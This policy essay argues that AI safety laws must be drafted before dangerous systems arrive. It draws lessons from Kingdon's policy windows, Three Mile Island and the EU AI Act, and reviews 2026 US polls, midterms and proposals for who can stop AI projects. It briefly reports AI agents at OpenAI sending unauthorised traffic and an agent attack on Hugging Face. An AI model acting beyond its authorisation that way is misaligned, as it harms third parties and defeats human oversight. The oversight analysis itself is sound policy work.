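Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, but governments did not agree to limit them until the Montreal Protocol of 1987. They agreed partly because British scientists reported severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Diplomats were already discussing CFCs, and they settled on limits 28 months after the report. AI policy has a similar timing problem, because governments would need to adopt most remedies for slow safety research before dangerous systems arrive.

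### Kingdon's account of policy change

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why officials ignore an idea for years and then suddenly adopt it. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews over four years with people involved in American health and transport policy.

Kingdon concluded that large changes usually happen when three conditions coincide. Officials must see something as a problem they ought to fix, often because a disaster has drawn attention to it. Specialists must have a proposal ready that looks workable and affordable. And politicians must be willing to act, perhaps because of an election or a change in the public mood. These conditions develop largely independently, and Kingdon called the moment when they come together a "policy window".

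Policy windows tend to close quickly because attention shifts, sympathetic officials leave, or the government takes a small step and considers the matter settled. Few people can write a good law in a few weeks, so an existing proposal has a large advantage. Kingdon's account explains past decisions better than it predicts new ones, since it is easy to say afterwards that a window was open. But it helps identify which condition is missing.

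### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The instruments were misleading, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve before it did serious damage. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wanted to send all its customers clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

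In December 1979, nine months after the accident, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and spread such lessons. A presidential commission had recommended a similar body in October. The operators could also copy the US Navy, which had run reactors under strict inspection for decades. The institute's first head was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

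The institute grades each plant and shares the grades with the heads of the other companies. These executives had good reason to care, since another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. In 1987 the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then criticised the management of the company that owned the plant so severely that the company's two top executives soon left.

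AI companies share part of this motive, because an attack by one company's agents could lead to rules for all of them. But most nuclear operators at the time were regional monopolies, so they lost little by helping one another. AI companies compete for the same customers and treat much of the information an inspector would need as a trade secret.

### Why waiting for an accident is a poor plan

Three Mile Island was frightening enough to make people act, but limited enough for them to recover. Nobody can count on the first serious AI accident being similar. Suppose a fraction *f* of such accidents are irreversible, and governments act only after *n* of them. The chance that all *n* are recoverable is

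$$(1-f)^n.$$

If one accident in ten is irreversible and governments act after a single accident, the chance that they act before an irreversible one is 90%. If they need three accidents, the chance falls to 73%. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and the true fraction would probably rise as systems became more capable.

Governments also need time to respond. The nuclear operators took nine months to found their institute, which was fast. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows almost fivefold in nine months. A rule based on the systems that caused an accident would, by the time it took effect, apply to much more capable ones.

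A near miss can warn people with much less harm than a disaster, if they recognise it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites a finding by a scientific panel established by the United Nations that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026. They did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, the month of the attack on Hugging Face. The panel warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

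### After the Hugging Face attack

The attack and a resignation in September made loss of control a political subject. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests Anthropic's alignment work, stayed but put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Robert O'Callahan later left Google because his work on faster chips would speed up AI.

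Some politicians had already heard the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Representative Greg Casar had been persuaded by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. After the attack and Coxon's resignation, Soares went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six came by with basic questions, such as how much time they had. This fits Kingdon's account, in which years of explaining an idea have an effect when an event makes people want to hear it.

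A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI agents, with witnesses from METR and Apollo Research. One viewer, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought senators of both parties understood the incidents well and wanted stricter liability and new laws. One senator asked whether Congress should make recursive self-improvement illegal. The viewer was enthusiastic, and the account covers only a small part of Congress. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over hacking incidents, though Axios reported that its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

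President Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal and external reviews. The Associated Press reported that it also includes a board committee at each company, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment. It may have encouraged OpenAI to admit outside evaluators, but it also lets the government say it has acted, which Kingdon thought was one way a policy window could close.

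By the autumn of 2026, many officials recognised the problem and specialists had several proposals ready. The main missing condition was political will, because Trump still opposed both binding rules and a slowdown.

### What Americans say they want

Most Americans disagree with the president about the pace of AI development. In a poll of adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on 24–28 September, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Among Democrats, 76% answered "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. Labow (2026), writing for the pollsters in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to make human control of AI a priority, while fewer than half said the same of competing with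 China.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, in which very few wanted to stop AI development completely. Most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A politician could cite this survey to support either a slowdown or a race.

Preferences also matter less to politicians if they don't affect votes. In the autumn, the pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought AI was at least somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival, but AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime. Shor also said AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the whole previous year.

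In NBC's exit poll on election day in November, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing against the Republicans. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) names the cost of living, the war with Iran and the direction of the country as the main concerns.

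The clearest effect on voting involved data centres. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building a data centre in their community. It also reports that in Ohio, opponents of local data centres voted for the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat. Some of them would have voted for him anyway. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its noise or electricity use may also have no view on misaligned agents, so a politician could satisfy many of these voters with planning rules that do nothing for safety research.

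### The midterms and the money

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Mesa (2026) reports in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that they won at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats. Wiblin later counted 56 senators, a total that would include Alaska and Mississippi, where news organisations had not called the races by 4 November.

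Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates, campaigned on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its donors include Dario Amodei. Anthropic funds a related non-profit, Public First Action, but barred it from spending the company's money on elections.

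NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a lower total of $79 million for AI super PACs, counting only House and Senate races.

Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with at least 41 of the 48 whom Leading the Future backed. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate does not show that it was more persuasive. Shortly before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

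The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator who lost a normally safe seat. In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds's campaign for governor, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

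Money may still have more influence in Congress than it had over voters. A law has to pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, so an industry can block it by winning at any one of these stages. Donations can also get a lobbyist a meeting, and with it a chance to weaken a bill that its opponents cannot stop. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections, so the AI networks were not the technology industry's largest spenders.

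### What the new Congress can do

The new Congress meets in January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The table assumes that Democrats hold 255 House seats and 54 to 56 Senate seats, and that all of them agree.

| Route | Votes needed | Republicans needed | Can the president block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI law that the president signs | 218 in the House, 60 in the Senate | 4 to 6 senators | Yes |
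| Separate AI law over his veto | 290 in the House, 67 in the Senate | About 35 representatives and 11 to 13 senators | No |
| AI rule inside a defence or spending bill | 218 in the House, 60 in the Senate | 4 to 6 senators | Yes, but he would lose the whole bill |
| Hearings and subpoenas | Usually a committee majority | None | Not when the witnesses are companies |
| Rejecting a nominee | A Senate majority | None | No |

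Wiblin thinks 60 senators might support an AI bill, since Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn already want action. He doubts that 67 would support one strict enough to slow frontier AI development. Weaker measures might attract that many votes, such as whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports, or a requirement to secure model weights against theft before training more powerful models.

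Trump might sign a compromise only if it overrode state laws, as Leading the Future wants. Prominent safety groups rejected such a trade in the Great American AI Act. They would have to decide again whether a federal rule was worth more than the state laws it replaced, with a friendlier Congress but perhaps less time.

Defence and spending bills are a more promising way to secure funding than to pass strict rules. Trump's science adviser has said that CAISI could use a larger budget, so Trump may not object to an increase. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that legislatures also attach conditions to funding for government AI programmes, such as requiring suppliers to say who can stop their systems. But opponents of regulation can use these bills too. In 2025, Republicans tried to use a budget bill to block state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

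Congressional investigations can start soonest. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey joking that technology executives will have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Wiblin wants committees to ask under oath which models companies are training, how much compute they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety tests. The answers would help estimate when dangerous systems might arrive, but a hearing can't make a company delay such a system.

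Wiblin expects that only another shocking incident would change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override him. He therefore wants people to draft laws now, while they have time to think. He warns that after such an incident, most of the legislators involved would know less about AI and the public would want a simple answer, probably "ban superintelligence". Wiblin favours a slowdown, but a draft would be useful even to people who hope never to need it.

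### How Europe used its window

The European Union already had a draft AI law when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and drew public attention to AI. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. Legislators were still debating it, so they could add duties for general-purpose models instead of starting a new law. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models in late 2023, partly to protect European start-ups, but accepted a compromise. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

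No European president could veto it. An ordinary EU law needs a majority in Parliament and the support of at least 55% of the member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. That is a demanding requirement, but a single leader usually can't block a law.

The Act still took almost three years to get from proposal to approval, and the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Europe also has few frontier companies, so it has little influence over a model that an American company trains and uses only on its own premises.

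### Whether the warnings serve incumbents

Some critics of rules that favour incumbents also suspect that leading AI companies exaggerate the danger to get such rules. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company can benefit from a rule even if it sincerely believes in it. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the companies under review must not write the rules.

But the industry is divided. Anthropic's leaders helped fund the campaign for stricter rules, and OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against them. Mowshowitz also points out that AI companies discourage employees from talking about extinction, which would be strange if they were using fear as marketing. Researchers who quit highly paid jobs to issue warnings gain little from rules that favour their former employers.

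A particular rule may still be unfair. Legislators can reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers, sharing the cost of inspection, and asking independent experts to set the thresholds. They should also be suspicious of a weak national law that overrides stronger state laws, since it could serve large companies better than strict rules would.

### Emergency powers and hurried laws

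A government that can stop an AI company can also punish one whose owners it dislikes. Leicht describes current American policy as licensing "by executive fiat", which can be very harsh but becomes lax when politicians lose interest. The president already has considerable power over AI companies, with few rules about how to use it. A law could limit that power by defining the danger, requiring published reasons and allowing a quick appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest keeping any emergency stop short and allowing only an independent body to extend it.

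The USA PATRIOT Act shows what can happen when legislators hurry. It became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Justice Department had wanted several of the Act's surveillance powers for years, so the proposals were ready when the attacks happened. The National Security Agency later relied on one section to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not allow this.

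As a safeguard, Congress had set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but it then made 14 of them permanent. Expiry dates therefore don't guarantee protection against abuse, and they could also let a useful AI safety rule lapse after public attention has faded. Regular reviews and thresholds that a regulator can update may work better. For example, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the amount of training compute above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

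Drafting laws before an emergency reduces the risk of bad law and abuse, because critics have time to find the mistakes. Drafters still can't be certain what future systems will do, so a draft from 2026 would need revision even if Congress passed it in 2027.

### Who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* asks which identifiable people have the authority, information, independence and time to stop a dangerous AI project. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with nothing connecting them. The table applies their question to late 2026.

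| Who | What they can stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Their own training runs and releases | Stopping may cost them their lead |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | They can only advise and publish |
| CAISI | Nothing | It tests models that companies provide |
| The US president | Exports of a model | No AI law says when to act |
| A California court | Unsafe practices at OpenAI, if the state wins its case | A lawsuit is slow and follows the harm |
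| The European Commission | Availability of a model in the EU | Weak influence over models used only inside American companies |

Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with disclosures that a company can make on its own. The company would name the person responsible for each important decision, say who can overrule that person, and report whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop. It would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If checking keeps falling behind, the company is starting each new model with questions about the last one still unanswered.

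The next step would be a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop large training runs, releases of highly capable models, or agents working outside a restricted environment. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, so no supervisor would depend on the company it inspects. The contract would take effect only when enough companies had signed, which would reduce the disadvantage of signing first. Before the Federal Reserve existed, American banks did something similar through the New York clearing house, which examined its members and could expel them.

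A company could still withdraw from the contract when stopping became expensive, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting oversight will need a law. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions and might benefit if companies adopted the plan. The group also admits that legal authority may not be enough. Switzerland's financial regulator had wide powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.
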